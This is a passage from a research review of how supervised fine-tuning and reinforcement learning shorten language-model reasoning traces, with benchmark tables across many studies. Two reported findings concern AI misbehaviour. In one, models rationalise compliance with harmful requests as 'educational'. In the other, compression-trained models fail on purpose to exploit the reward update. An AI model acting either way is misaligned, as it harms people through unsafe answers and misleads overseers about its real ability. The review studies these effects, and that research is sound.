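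The summaries added almost nothing on AIME24, where the student started at 14.7%. But the summaries removed exploration, which is different from trimming redundancy. Suppose the task is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. A full trace might show the teacher multiplying 3 by 8, finding no use for the other two numbers, trying a few sums, and then thinking of fractions. A summary would say that 3 − 8/3 is 1/3 and that 8 divided by 1/3 is 24. Each step is correct, but the summary doesn't show why anyone would begin with 8/3. The teacher wrote it after finding the answer, which the student doesn't have when choosing the first step. Trimming redundancy would remove filler and repeated confirmations but keep the failed attempts, so the student would still see how a solver moves from one idea to the next.

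The result for summaries is therefore evidence only about compressors that drop the whole search, not about milder trimming. It agrees with the experiment by Yu, Yuan and colleagues, in which short traces worked better in a mixture if they kept their checks and alternative attempts.

Results from Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the 24 puzzle, are further evidence that the search is the valuable part. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on 20,000 long Countdown traces, and it scored 41.7% on AIME24 and 53.0% on GPQA Diamond. It beat the student trained on summaries of real mathematics problems, even though the game contains no algebra, geometry or science. It also wrote about half as much on AIME24 as the student trained on full mathematics traces, so a trace can be considerably shorter and still teach a model to search. The search habits may already have been latent in the base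 model, since InternLM2.5-20B-Base, which is larger but started with weaker mathematics, barely improved on MATH500 after the same training, from 53.7% to 54.5%.

Short solutions also vary in quality. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model on human-written mathematics solutions, some with missing steps, lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Fine-tuning it on the teacher's summaries for the same problems raised the score slightly. Brevity alone clearly doesn't explain the drop, but missing steps may not be the whole reason either, because the two sets also differ in style and accuracy.

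Training on summaries weakened safety much less than training on full traces. Ren and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter models 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. The models complied fully with 20.0% of the requests before fine-tuning, 23.3% after training on summaries and 53.7% after training on full traces. The model trained on full traces often reasoned its way into answering, for example by deciding the request was for educational purposes. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own reluctance as another. If so, compression that preserves the search may also preserve this side effect. The students were base models without safety training, so the numbers may differ for a model that has learned to refuse.

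### Stronger and weaker students

The comparison between full traces and summaries gives a different result in smaller models. The table shows the points gained from eight passes of training on full traces instead of summaries. A minus sign means summaries did better.

| Student | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.7 | −1.6 | −17.7 | −6.9 |
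| Qwen3-4B-Base | +19.0 | +2.4 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +34.4 | −0.8 | +3.4 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | +49.0 | +14.8 | +15.0 | −2.8 |

Training on full mathematics traces improved mathematics in students with 4 billion parameters or more, but only the largest student also gained much in programming and science. Unfinished answers may again be part of the reason the middle two gained little in those subjects, as the 4-billion-parameter student still averaged 22,200 tokens on programming problems.

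The smallest student never got past the verbose stage. After eight passes it averaged 29,900 tokens on AIME24, close to the cap. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. Ren and colleagues also scored the smallest and largest students' predictions on 11 long training responses. The largest student's advantage was concentrated on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction. They conclude that the smallest student learned local calculation but not when to reconsider. They ranked the words by frequency, which favours common ones, but the result fits the smallest student's repeated checking.

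The small student scored 27.1% on GPQA Diamond with summaries and 9.4% with full traces, but guessing would give 25% because each question has four options. Summaries had taught it to finish and give an answer in the right form, but there is no evidence that it could work out the science. A weak model can therefore imitate brevity as well as verbosity. Imitated brevity is harder to spot because the model gives a tidy solution instead of running out of tokens, so someone has to check the answer.

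Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, reached a similar conclusion about size with ten students. (This is a third Li group, separate from the ones that study entropy and parity.) They trained each student on 7,500 mathematics problems, with long traces from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, or short ones from an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. These are the average scores of the Qwen students on five mathematics tests:

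| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The Llama students showed the same reversal between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on a mixture of one long trace to four short ones raised its score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. Size isn't the only factor, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size. The words whose ranking changed most after training on long traces were largely stylistic ones such as "wait" and "But", which is consistent with surface imitation.

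These short traces come from a different model and aren't compressed versions of the long ones. They probably resemble what the students already write, so familiarity could explain some of their advantage. In a separate comparison, the 0.5-billion-parameter student also did better with traces from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one.

Li, Yue and colleagues may also have stopped training too early. They gave the smaller students two passes at a low learning rate. With the same rate and number of passes, Ren and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model had improved in mathematics but was still below its starting point on GPQA Diamond. At Ren and colleagues' higher default rate, Qwen2.5-3B-Base fell from 58.7% on MATH500 to 53.9% after two passes, but reached 60.6% after eight, a very small gain over its starting score.

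The model size at which long traces become useful is probably not fixed at 3 billion parameters. Griot and colleagues' smallest student had only 0.8 billion, yet it did better with full traces than with rewritten ones under both teachers. It belonged to a newer generation of models and was trained on nearly 40 times as many traces.

### How much data, and from whom

Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning often use very different data for the two methods. Ren and colleagues matched the problems and the number of updates, and SFT scored 66.0% on AIME24 while reinforcement learning reached at most 19.7%. But the SFT student was copying a model more than twice its size, while the reinforcement learning student had only its own attempts to learn from.

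Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tried to compare reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on more equal terms. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve general reasoning benchmarks, where reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they first used about 15,000 correct traces, one per question, generated either by Qwen3-14B or by the copy of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on either set matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but fell short on general reasoning. Traces from the Qwen2.5-7B copy worked better than traces from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a 70/30 mixture of the two worked best.

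Reinforcement learning, however, had used eight attempts per question. When Hou and colleagues trained SFT on the same number of correct attempts, about 39,000 traces, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on general reasoning. When they added about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match the total, SFT did equally well, and with a 90/10 mixture of sources it did better. On Qwen3-8B-Base, though, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement learning 42.5, so it is safer to call the result a tie.

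Some of these differences may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the student trained on Qwen3-14B's traces scored 1.1%, while guessing would score about 10%. The scoring program probably failed to extract most of the student's answers. A model that keeps its old answer format has a large advantage on such a test, which may be one reason why traces written by a copy of the student worked better.

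Hou and colleagues attribute the effect of scale to larger datasets including more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had a model label the methods in each trace and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Student models trained on more traces used the rare methods more often on other subjects, and got more questions right with them.

They support this with a theorem about a one-layer model in which each question has *K* solution methods. Reinforcement learning generalises to problems whichever method they need. SFT generalises to problems whose method makes up at least 1/log *K* of the training traces, but succeeds at most half the time when that share is 1/*K* or less. With 100 methods, and ignoring constants, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. At most four methods can reach 22%, and collecting more traces from the same source doesn't systematically increase a rare method's share.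 The theorem therefore explains the benefit of changing the mixture better than the benefit of adding data.

Hou and colleagues didn't compress any traces, but their results suggest a drawback to keeping only the shortest correct solution to each question. A method that usually needs a longer solution will tend to disappear from the dataset, even if it is the one that works on unfamiliar problems. A developer could instead keep several different solutions to each question and shorten each one.

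## Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning for shortening reasoning

Many researchers use reinforcement learning to shorten traces, and some argue that SFT can't do this properly. They think a model should write little on easy problems and a lot on hard ones, and that it can only learn which are which by attempting them and seeing how often it succeeds.

### Compression that depends on difficulty

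Singh, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right*, test this view with a method called TRAAC. It trains a model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and compresses the model's traces along the way:

1. The model attempts a problem eight times, and its success rate marks the problem as easy, medium or hard.
2. A program splits each trace into steps at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". It scores each step by how much attention the model pays to it at the end of its thinking, as a sign of how much the answer depends on that step.
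3. The program deletes the lowest-scoring steps, up to 60% of them on easy problems, 40% on medium ones and 20% on hard ones.
4. The model answers again from the steps that remain.
5. The update compares eight traces drawn at random from the originals and their compressed versions.

A correct answer earns 4 points, proper formatting up to 1, and brevity up to 2. Only correct answers can earn points for brevity, and the program judges a trace's length against recent traces for problems of the same difficulty. The main part of the length score is

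$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\frac{\ell - m}{0.1\,m}\right)}$$

where *ℓ* is the length of the trace and *m* is the median for that difficulty. A trace of median length scores 0.5, one that is 20% shorter scores 0.88, and one that is 20% longer scores 0.12.

A compressed trace gets a higher reward than the longer original if it still leads to the right answer, and a lower reward if the cut ruins the answer. The model therefore gets evidence about which cuts are safe.

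Singh and colleagues compared TRAAC with three other reinforcement learning methods and with TokenSkip. L1-Max trains a model to stay within a token limit, LC-R1 uses a separate model to remove parts of the trace, and AdaptThink teaches a model to choose between thinking and answering directly. The table gives averages over two sets of competition problems (AIME and AMC), GPQA Diamond, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of hard reasoning puzzles.

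| Method | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B tokens | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.8% | 7,600 | 40.5% | 6,700 |
| TokenSkip (SFT) | 19.4% | 8,300 | 29.4% | 7,200 |
| L1-Max | 38.0% | 5,900 | 36.0% | 2,300 |
| LC-R1 | 27.2% | 1,900 | 20.3% | 2,900 |
| AdaptThink | 40.3% | 6,800 | 35.0% | 5,300 |
| TRAAC | 48.2% | 4,800 | 43.8% | 5,800 |

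Fine-tuning with TokenSkip cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 39.8% to 19.4% and lengthened its traces from 7,600 tokens to 8,300. But LC-R1, which uses reinforcement learning, did even worse than TokenSkip on the 7-billion-parameter model, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't prevent accuracy loss.

Much of TRAAC's lead also comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. When Singh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B only for correct answers, not for brevity, its accuracy rose to 46.5%, which accounts for 6.7 of TRAAC's 8.4 points. Its traces also shrank to 6,100 tokens.

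Two further tests measure more directly whether the length of a model's reasoning fits the problem. OverthinkingBench contains simple questions that need hardly any reasoning, while UnderthinkingBench contains puzzles on which reasoning helps. A model gets a high combined score only if it answers the simple questions correctly with few tokens and solves the puzzles.

| Model | Simple questions | Tokens | Hard puzzles | Tokens | Combined score |
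|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 1,200 | 34.3% | 7,100 | 48.1 |
| with TokenSkip | 78.2% | 3,500 | 14.8% | 7,900 | 23.6 |
| with TRAAC | 89.8% | 600 | 41.1% | 4,700 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 78.5% | 900 | 12.7% | 6,200 | 21.6 |
| with TokenSkip | 57.0% | 3,900 | 8.6% | 7,200 | 14.1 |
| with TRAAC | 81.8% | 1,000 | 22.3% | 5,900 | 34.2 |

With TRAAC, Qwen3-4B halved its traces on simple questions and cut them by a third on hard puzzles, roughly as a model should if it has learned how much reasoning a problem needs. The DeepSeek model became more accurate on both tests but did not shorten its traces on the simple questions. TokenSkip, which is meant to shorten reasoning, tripled or quadrupled the length of answers to simple questions.

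### Why TokenSkip did so badly

Xia and colleagues had reported much better results for TokenSkip in their original experiments. These are their figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Requested ratio | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | MATH500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 86.2% | 213 | 48.6% | 503 |
| 0.9 | 86.1% | 198 | 47.8% | 448 |
| 0.7 | 82.5% | 150 | 46.7% | 349 |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 113 | 40.2% | 292 |

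Larger models lost less accuracy. At a ratio of 0.5, GSM8K accuracy fell by 9.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 5.4 for the 7-billion version and 1.7 for the 14-billion. The MATH500 results understate how well the method works, because Xia and colleagues lowered the token cap in proportion to the requested ratio. With the full cap of 1,024 tokens, the model scored 1.3 to 2.6 points higher than the original at ratios of 0.7 to 0.9.

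*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* later tested TokenSkip and also found small losses, between 2.1% and 4.3% of the original accuracy. The models wrote only 10–20% fewer tokens, although the requested cuts averaged 30%.

The original experiments used models that write a few hundred tokens per problem, and tested them on the kinds of problems they were trained on. Xia and colleagues say they did not test models with long traces. Deleting connecting words does little harm in a 200-token solution to a school problem, but in an 8,000-token trace, words like "but" and "wait" can mark where the model revises its reasoning, and the scorer may well delete them. Singh and colleagues also requested a ratio of 0.5, the heaviest compression in TokenSkip's standard training data.

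After TokenSkip training, Qwen3-4B averaged 9,600 tokens per response on AIME and got 5.8% of the answers right. Singh and colleagues capped responses at 10,000 tokens, so the model probably failed to finish most of its answers. These lengths suggest that the training did not teach it even a concise style.

One possible reason, given in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), is that the token that ends a trace appears only once per training example, and the SFT loss gives it no more weight than any other token. More training might have helped, since Ren and colleagues saw the same combination of long traces and low scores early in their runs, and it faded later.

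The cap exaggerates TRAAC's lead over the untrained model too. Before training, Qwen3-4B averaged 9,200 tokens on AIME, so the cap must have cut off many of its answers. When Singh and colleagues raised the cap to 15,000 tokens for both training and testing, the untrained model's AIME score rose from 27.6% to 47.7%, and TRAAC's average lead on AIME, AMC and GPQA Diamond shrank from 10.4 points to 3.5. Singh and colleagues don't report a TokenSkip result with the higher cap.

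### SFT on better compressed traces

Singh and colleagues also tried SFT with their own compressor. They had Qwen3-32B write 1,400 traces, compressed these with TRAAC's attention scores, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the result. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets:

| Training | AIME | AMC | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% (9,200) | 68.2% (7,000) | 45.2% (7,600) |
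| SFT, TokenSkip | 5.8% (9,600) | 27.7% (8,700) | 32.3% (7,800) |
| SFT, TRAAC's compressor | 26.1% (8,800) | 59.5% (6,600) | 42.0% (6,900) |
| TRAAC | 45.5% (6,700) | 79.5% (4,200) | 47.2% (4,200) |

Singh and colleagues say that fine-tuning on their compressed traces preserves the model's accuracy. This is roughly true on AIME, but the model lost 8.7 points on AMC and 3.2 on GPQA Diamond, and it saved only 4–9% of the tokens. Its average loss was 4.5 points, compared with 25 for TokenSkip.

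Both models learned by SFT, so SFT alone can't explain most of TokenSkip's loss. The compression method is the more likely cause. TRAAC's compressor removes whole steps that get little of the model's attention and leaves the others readable, while TokenSkip deletes words throughout. Compression quality also matters under reinforcement learning. When TRAAC deleted steps at random instead of by attention, its average on the same three tests fell from 57.4% to 46.4%, slightly below the untrained model.

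However, 1,400 examples may have changed the student very little, which would explain the small loss in accuracy and the small reduction in trace length. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with enough data to shorten the traces substantially. The comparison with full TRAAC is also uneven, because TRAAC drew on a dataset of about 17,000 problems and trained the model on its own attempts, while the SFT student trained only on traces from a model eight times its size.

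### Penalising length only on mastered problems

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, use a simpler rule. (This is a fourth Li group, from Peking University and Xiaomi.) The model attempts each problem eight times, and length counts against it only if all eight answers are correct. The reward for an attempt *y* is

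$$r(y) = c(y) - g \cdot \max\left(0,\ \frac{\ell(y) - L_{\text{med}}}{L_{\text{max}} - L_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *ℓ* is the length of the attempt, and *g* is 1 if the model has mastered the problem and 0 otherwise. The other two terms are the median and maximum lengths of the correct attempts. There is no penalty if these two lengths are equal.

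Suppose all eight attempts are correct, with a median length of 8,000 tokens and a maximum of 12,000. An attempt of 7,000 tokens receives a reward of 1, one of 10,000 receives 0.5, and the longest receives 0. If any attempt is wrong, the correct ones all receive 1 regardless of length. The reward therefore never pushes the model to shorten its work on a problem that it sometimes fails.

Li, Duo and colleagues trained MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, on 113,000 mathematics problems, with mastered problems making up 10% of each batch. Its responses became 18.8% shorter at a cost of 0.3 points of accuracy, and 37.5% shorter at a cost of 2.7 points. They then tested a version that had lost 3 points on AIME on other subjects:

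| Test | Subject | Change in score | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | −1.7 | −31.7% |
| MATH500 | Easier mathematics | −0.8 | −41.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | +3.7 | −31.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −1.3 | −22.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | −0.4 | −34.8% |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | +1.1 | −33.4% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | +0.9 | −22.8% |

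The model was trained to be brief only on mathematics, but it became briefer in every subject tested, with little loss of accuracy. Some of the gain in programming comes from the length cap, since about 18% of the code answers had previously exceeded it and now fit. The experiment has no SFT arm, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning made the brevity carry over. The 20–40% cut in every subject could also come from a general habit of brevity. The cut was steeper on MATH500 than on AIME25, which suggests that the model adjusts to difficulty, but this is only one comparison.

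Better evidence comes from Li, Duo and colleagues, who removed the length penalty and went back to rewarding accuracy alone. Most of the reduction in length then disappeared. One model's responses went from 21% shorter than at the start to 10% shorter, and were only 3% shorter after a second round of compression and recovery. The longest responses, often on unsolved problems, had stayed near the token limit throughout. But the shortest, on problems the model solved easily, stayed short, so the reduction seems to have lasted where it didn't put accuracy at risk.

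The same experiments show that reinforcement learning can also teach a concise style. During compression, the model began to write fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd" and used "but" less often, although the reward depended only on length and correctness. Both changes reversed when training went back to optimising for accuracy.

Whenever compression continued for too long, the models also eventually began giving wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning. The reward formula never gives a wrong answer more than a correct one, but the update compares each attempt with the average for its problem. A long correct attempt on a mastered problem therefore becomes less likely, while eight wrong attempts at a problem all earn zero and produce no update. Li, Duo and colleagues think the model exploited this by failing on purpose, and they stop training when accuracy starts a sustained fall.

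In a much larger model, compression training on mathematics, code and logic also shortened agentic work. The number of rounds on SWE-bench Verified fell from 110 to 96, and the success rate fell from 73.4% to 72.3%. Training the agent directly to be concise cut its average trajectory from 105,000 tokens to 34,200 and lowered its success rate by 1.8 points.

### Losing accuracy in SFT and regaining it afterwards

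Tanmay, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, use SFT and reinforcement learning one after the other, so the contribution of each stage is visible. GPT-4.1 wrote solutions to about 40,000 mathematics problems in a compact notation, with steps such as "SOLVE1: w = 70 / 5.5" and no ordinary language. Two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters learned this notation by SFT and then practised with RLVR. The table averages six mathematics tests and shows the better of two rewards for each model:

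| Model and stage | Average accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens on AIME24 | Tokens on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 37.5% | 5,800 | 7,481 | 2,545 |
| after SFT | 13.2% | 160 | 184 | 156 |
| after SFT and RLVR | 36.8% | 440 | 571 | 301 |
| Agentica-24K | 48.7% | 4,700 | 7,049 | 1,841 |
| after SFT | 13.5% | 120 | 126 | 97 |
| after SFT and RLVR | 43.0% | 850 | 1,307 | 424 |

SFT lowered the two models' scores by 24 and 35 points. RLVR then recovered 97% of the loss for the DeepSeek model and 84% for Agentica-24K, and the traces were still far shorter than the originals.

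Before training, Agentica-24K wrote almost four times as much on the harder AIME24 problems as on MATH500. This ratio fell to 1.3 after SFT and rose to about three after RLVR. The SFT student had learned a nearly fixed length, as expected from surface imitation, and RLVR made its length depend on the problem again. Similarly, RLVR repaired a student's inability to split merged steps in the arithmetic chains.

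The recovery looks somewhat better than it was, because the original models averaged more than 7,000 tokens on AIME24 under a cap of about 8,000, which probably lowered the scores that RLVR had to match. During RLVR, Tanmay and colleagues limited responses to 1,000 or 2,000 tokens. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000, the models drifted back to long traces, so the tighter limits caused much of the brevity.

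SFT was still useful because it cut the compute needed for the reinforcement learning stage by a factor of 7 to 10. The version of Agentica-24K trained without SFT collapsed after about 300 reinforcement learning updates.

Tanmay and colleagues attribute the loss during SFT to the compact traces, which follow a single straight path without words like "wait" that let a model revise its work. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) provides related evidence from physics problems, without any compression. Reinforcement learning left the overall amount of backtracking about the same but shifted it towards problems the model could solve. SFT made traces longer but reduced backtracking on both correct and incorrect attempts, so trace length is a poor guide to how much a model checks its work.

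### Three differences that the comparisons mix

When a reinforcement learning method beats an SFT method in these experiments, the two differ in at least three ways: the training objective, the source of the traces, and whether training accounts for how hard each problem is for the model.

| Method | Objective | Source of the traces | Feedback on difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSkip | SFT | The model itself, with words deleted | None |
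| SFT with TRAAC's compressor | SFT | Qwen3-32B, with steps deleted | None from the student itself |
| ORION, first stage | SFT | GPT-4.1 | None |
| ORION, second stage | Reward | The model itself | Indirect, through rewards on its own attempts |
| TRAAC | Reward | The model itself, sometimes with steps deleted | Success rate, updated throughout |
| Mastery-gated penalty | Reward | The model itself | Success rate, updated throughout |

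Reinforcement learning can shorten responses but make them less accurate if the reward gives too much weight to brevity. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a simple test with Llama-3.2-1B, in which a correct answer earned 1 and each token subtracted 0.005. After 50 updates, the average response to school problems had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. By these averages, the reward rose from 0.15 to 0.21, because using 49 fewer tokens added more to it than the 18-point drop in accuracy took away. TRAAC failed in a similar way when Singh and colleagues reduced the reward for correctness and let wrong answers earn points for brevity. Its accuracy on AMC fell to 34.9%, with responses of only 700 tokens.

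Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, can also provide feedback about right and wrong answers without reinforcement learning. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) reports that SFT on traces matched to difficulty taught models the right length and format, but often made them less accurate. A second stage of direct preference optimisation restored accuracy and kept the responses short.

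TokenSkip deletes tokens from the model's own traces, which leaves text the model would be unlikely to write. Zhao and colleagues report that SFT on a model's own short, correct traces beats more complex reinforcement learning methods, which suggests that the source of the traces can matter more than the training objective.

Bian, Zhang and Jin (2026) point out in *ExpThink* that existing reinforcement learning methods for compression mostly apply the same length penalty to every problem. The clearest evidence that this lowers accuracy comes from TRAAC, where Singh and colleagues removed the difficulty ratings and kept everything else. Qwen3-4B then compressed its traces by about the same proportion at every level of difficulty, and its accuracy on UnderthinkingBench fell from 41.1% to 36.5%. Its accuracy on simple questions barely changed.

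SFT can also use difficulty ratings. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model write a trace for each of 1,000 problems, then gave an ordinary model increasingly long portions of the trace until it found the answer. If the ordinary model needed no help, the training example was a direct answer. If it needed only the start of the trace, they kept that part, and if it never succeeded, they kept the whole trace. They then fine-tuned the reasoning model on these examples with standard SFT.

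After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept its average accuracy on five mathematics tests at about 41%, while its traces shrank from 13,800 tokens to 9,000. AdaptThink, a reinforcement learning method, reached the same accuracy with 11,300 tokens. SFT also made the model vary its trace length more with difficulty. Its traces had been about three times as long on AIME24 as on the easier MATH500, and were five times as long after training. This counts against the claim that only reinforcement learning can teach a model how much to write. However, the same method lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME25 by 11.9 points.

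Fan and colleagues also compared the model's own traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1. The model scored 53.3% on a set of 30 competition problems with its own traces and 26.7% with DeepSeek-R1's. But in their main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same model scored only 32.7% on those problems with its own traces. Most of the apparent advantage could therefore be due to chance.

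The clearest difference from reinforcement learning appeared outside mathematics. After *Hint Tuning*, the three DeepSeek models wrote 17–41% more on programming problems and 23–44% more on science questions than before training, with accuracy mostly unchanged or higher. Reinforcement learning on mathematics with the mastery-gated penalty shortened responses in both subjects. Fan and colleagues think their models fall back on fuller reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar, but that doesn't explain why the traces became longer than the original models'. Models they trained on ordinary long traces for similar problems also wrote more in both subjects, so the hint-tuned models may have learned some verbosity from the full traces in their training data.

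Difficulty feedback does not always lead a model to write less on easy problems. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward whose bonus shrinks as a trace grows, and shrinks faster on problems that the original model usually solves. With this reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model cut its traces on AIME24 from 14,195 tokens to 10,236, but its responses to school problems grew from 590 tokens to 1,052. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in three attempts rose on both, from 46.0% to 56.0% on AIME24 and from 79.4% to 85.7% on the school problems. The original model had probably been writing too little on the school problems.

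## Training on the model's own short traces

In many of the experiments where SFT on compressed traces went badly, another model had written the traces or a program had cut pieces out of them. Training the student on its own intact short traces helps a lot in most experiments, which it shouldn't if the SFT objective were the problem. However, a model can also lose much of its ability by training on its own correct solutions.

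### SFT on fresh samples

The largest savings come from Zhao and colleagues, the group that linked SFT to reinforcement learning (not the one that studied letter strings). They trained two reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on competition-style mathematics. Each round has four steps:

1. The model attempts each of 64 problems eight times.
2. A program keeps the attempts that reach the right answer within 3,500 tokens.
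3. The model makes one SFT update on those attempts.
4. The program discards them, and the updated model moves on to new problems.

The method began as reinforcement learning with a length limit. In the usual recipe, an attempt's weight in the update is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. Another term keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Zhao and colleagues argue that this term guards against the mistakes of a learned judge, which a program that checks answers and counts tokens doesn't make. Dividing by the spread, they add, exaggerates tiny differences when all the attempts are about equally good. They drop both, along with the group average, which leaves

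$$\text{update} \propto \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} R_i \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here *G* is the number of attempts at question *x*, and *R* is 1 if attempt *y* is correct and within the limit, and 0 otherwise. Failed attempts add nothing to the sum, so what remains is the SFT update for the successful ones.

Ordinary SFT uses the same formula, but its effect depends on which model generated the attempts. If the current model generated them, the update on average points in the direction that raises its chance of a short, correct answer. With a fixed dataset, this is true only of the first update. Later updates still use the original traces, so they pull the changed model back towards what it used to write. Fresh samples also provide feedback, because a shortcut that starts to cause mistakes will appear in fewer of the attempts that pass the filter.

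The table gives averages over five mathematics tests, with a cap of 32,768 tokens. L1 and LASER are reinforcement learning methods that reward brevity.

| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.0% | 10,178 | 73.3% | 8,199 |
| SFT, words deleted (TokenSkip) | 28.7% | 19,378 | 55.6% | 12,838 |
| SFT, low-entropy steps deleted | 40.8% | 8,819 | 46.0% | 9,348 |
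| SFT, shortest correct samples, one round | 55.6% | 7,892 | 71.6% | 8,089 |
| L1 | 57.8% | 2,268 | 67.3% | 2,356 |
| LASER | 59.8% | 4,909 | 72.8% | 3,660 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9% | 2,186 | 72.8% | 2,454 |

On-policy SFT cut the smaller model's traces by almost 80% with no loss of accuracy, so training with the SFT loss can produce short, accurate reasoning. All four SFT methods in the table start from the model's own traces, but the two that delete parts of those traces did far worse than the two that leave them whole.

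On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, the larger model scored 40.0% with 4,039 tokens per response, compared with 38.6% and 14,478 tokens before training. LASER also scored 40.0%, with 6,270 tokens. The model's average response was longer than the longest trace it had trained on, but, like Jiang and colleagues' student model, it may have kept some of its earlier tendency to write long responses. Zhao and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their results don't show what happens in other subjects.

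They also tested whether the samples have to be fresh. In a second run with the same filter, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote the traces for 50 updates in advance, trained on them in one pass, and repeated this seven times. On MATH500 its responses became only slightly shorter, and its accuracy fell substantially. The effect is surprisingly large, because the model had written these traces shortly before training on them. The learning rate in the main experiment was so low that 50 updates should barely change the model, so some other difference between the runs may have contributed.

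Training on fresh samples can still reduce accuracy. Dividing each trace's loss by that trace's length, which gives the tokens of short traces more weight, made both length and accuracy fall almost to zero after about 250 updates. Dividing by the length of the longest trace in the batch prevented this. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the model's most likely tokens, also made responses too short and less accurate.

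### Why the source of a trace matters

Munkhbat and colleagues developed the earlier, one-round version, and they compared a model's own traces with traces from elsewhere. The objective was SFT in every case. Besides choosing the shortest of 16 ordinary samples, they tried putting eight short worked examples by GPT-4o in the prompt, so that the student's own samples came out shorter to begin with. These are averages over five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters:

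| Source of the traces | GSM8K | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1% | 242 | 46.4% | 480 |
| Human solutions | 65.7% | 128 | 33.9% | 244 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 156 | 40.4% | 400 |
| The student, ordinary samples | 77.1% | 214 | 47.6% | 433 |
| The student, prompted with short examples | 75.9% | 153 | 47.4% | 364 |

On school problems, training on GPT-4o's traces worked as well as training on the student's own, at about the same length. On the harder problems, GPT-4o's traces lowered the score by 6 points, while the student's own traces did not lower it and gave shorter responses. The source of the traces therefore seems to matter more when the problems are difficult for the student.

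Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Shape of Thought*. They fine-tuned small models on correct human solutions, correct solutions from a larger model, or solutions from the larger model that end in a wrong answer. Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH500 after training on the human solutions, 19% after the wrong ones and 23% after the correct ones from the larger model. On GSM8K, with only 594 traces of each kind, the scores were 29%, 40% and 38%.

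On the MATH data, the student's loss at the start of training was already lower on the larger model's solutions (0.57 or 0.58 per token, whether right or wrong) than on the human ones (0.86). These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of 56% and 42%. Much of the human text is therefore unlikely under the student model for reasons unrelated to mathematics, such as unfamiliar phrasing, and training has to fit these features too. The wrong traces also contain many good steps. In a sample of ten wrong traces from the larger model, six had only minor errors, while four of ten traces with correct answers were fundamentally flawed.

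Familiar text does not make up for bad reasoning, however. Chandra and colleagues had the larger model write solutions full of invented formulas. The student's starting loss on these was low, at 0.59, but it scored only 8% after training on them. On the arithmetic game Countdown, Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on correct traces and 16% after training on wrong ones. A low starting loss means that a student can learn easily from a trace, including any mistakes in it.

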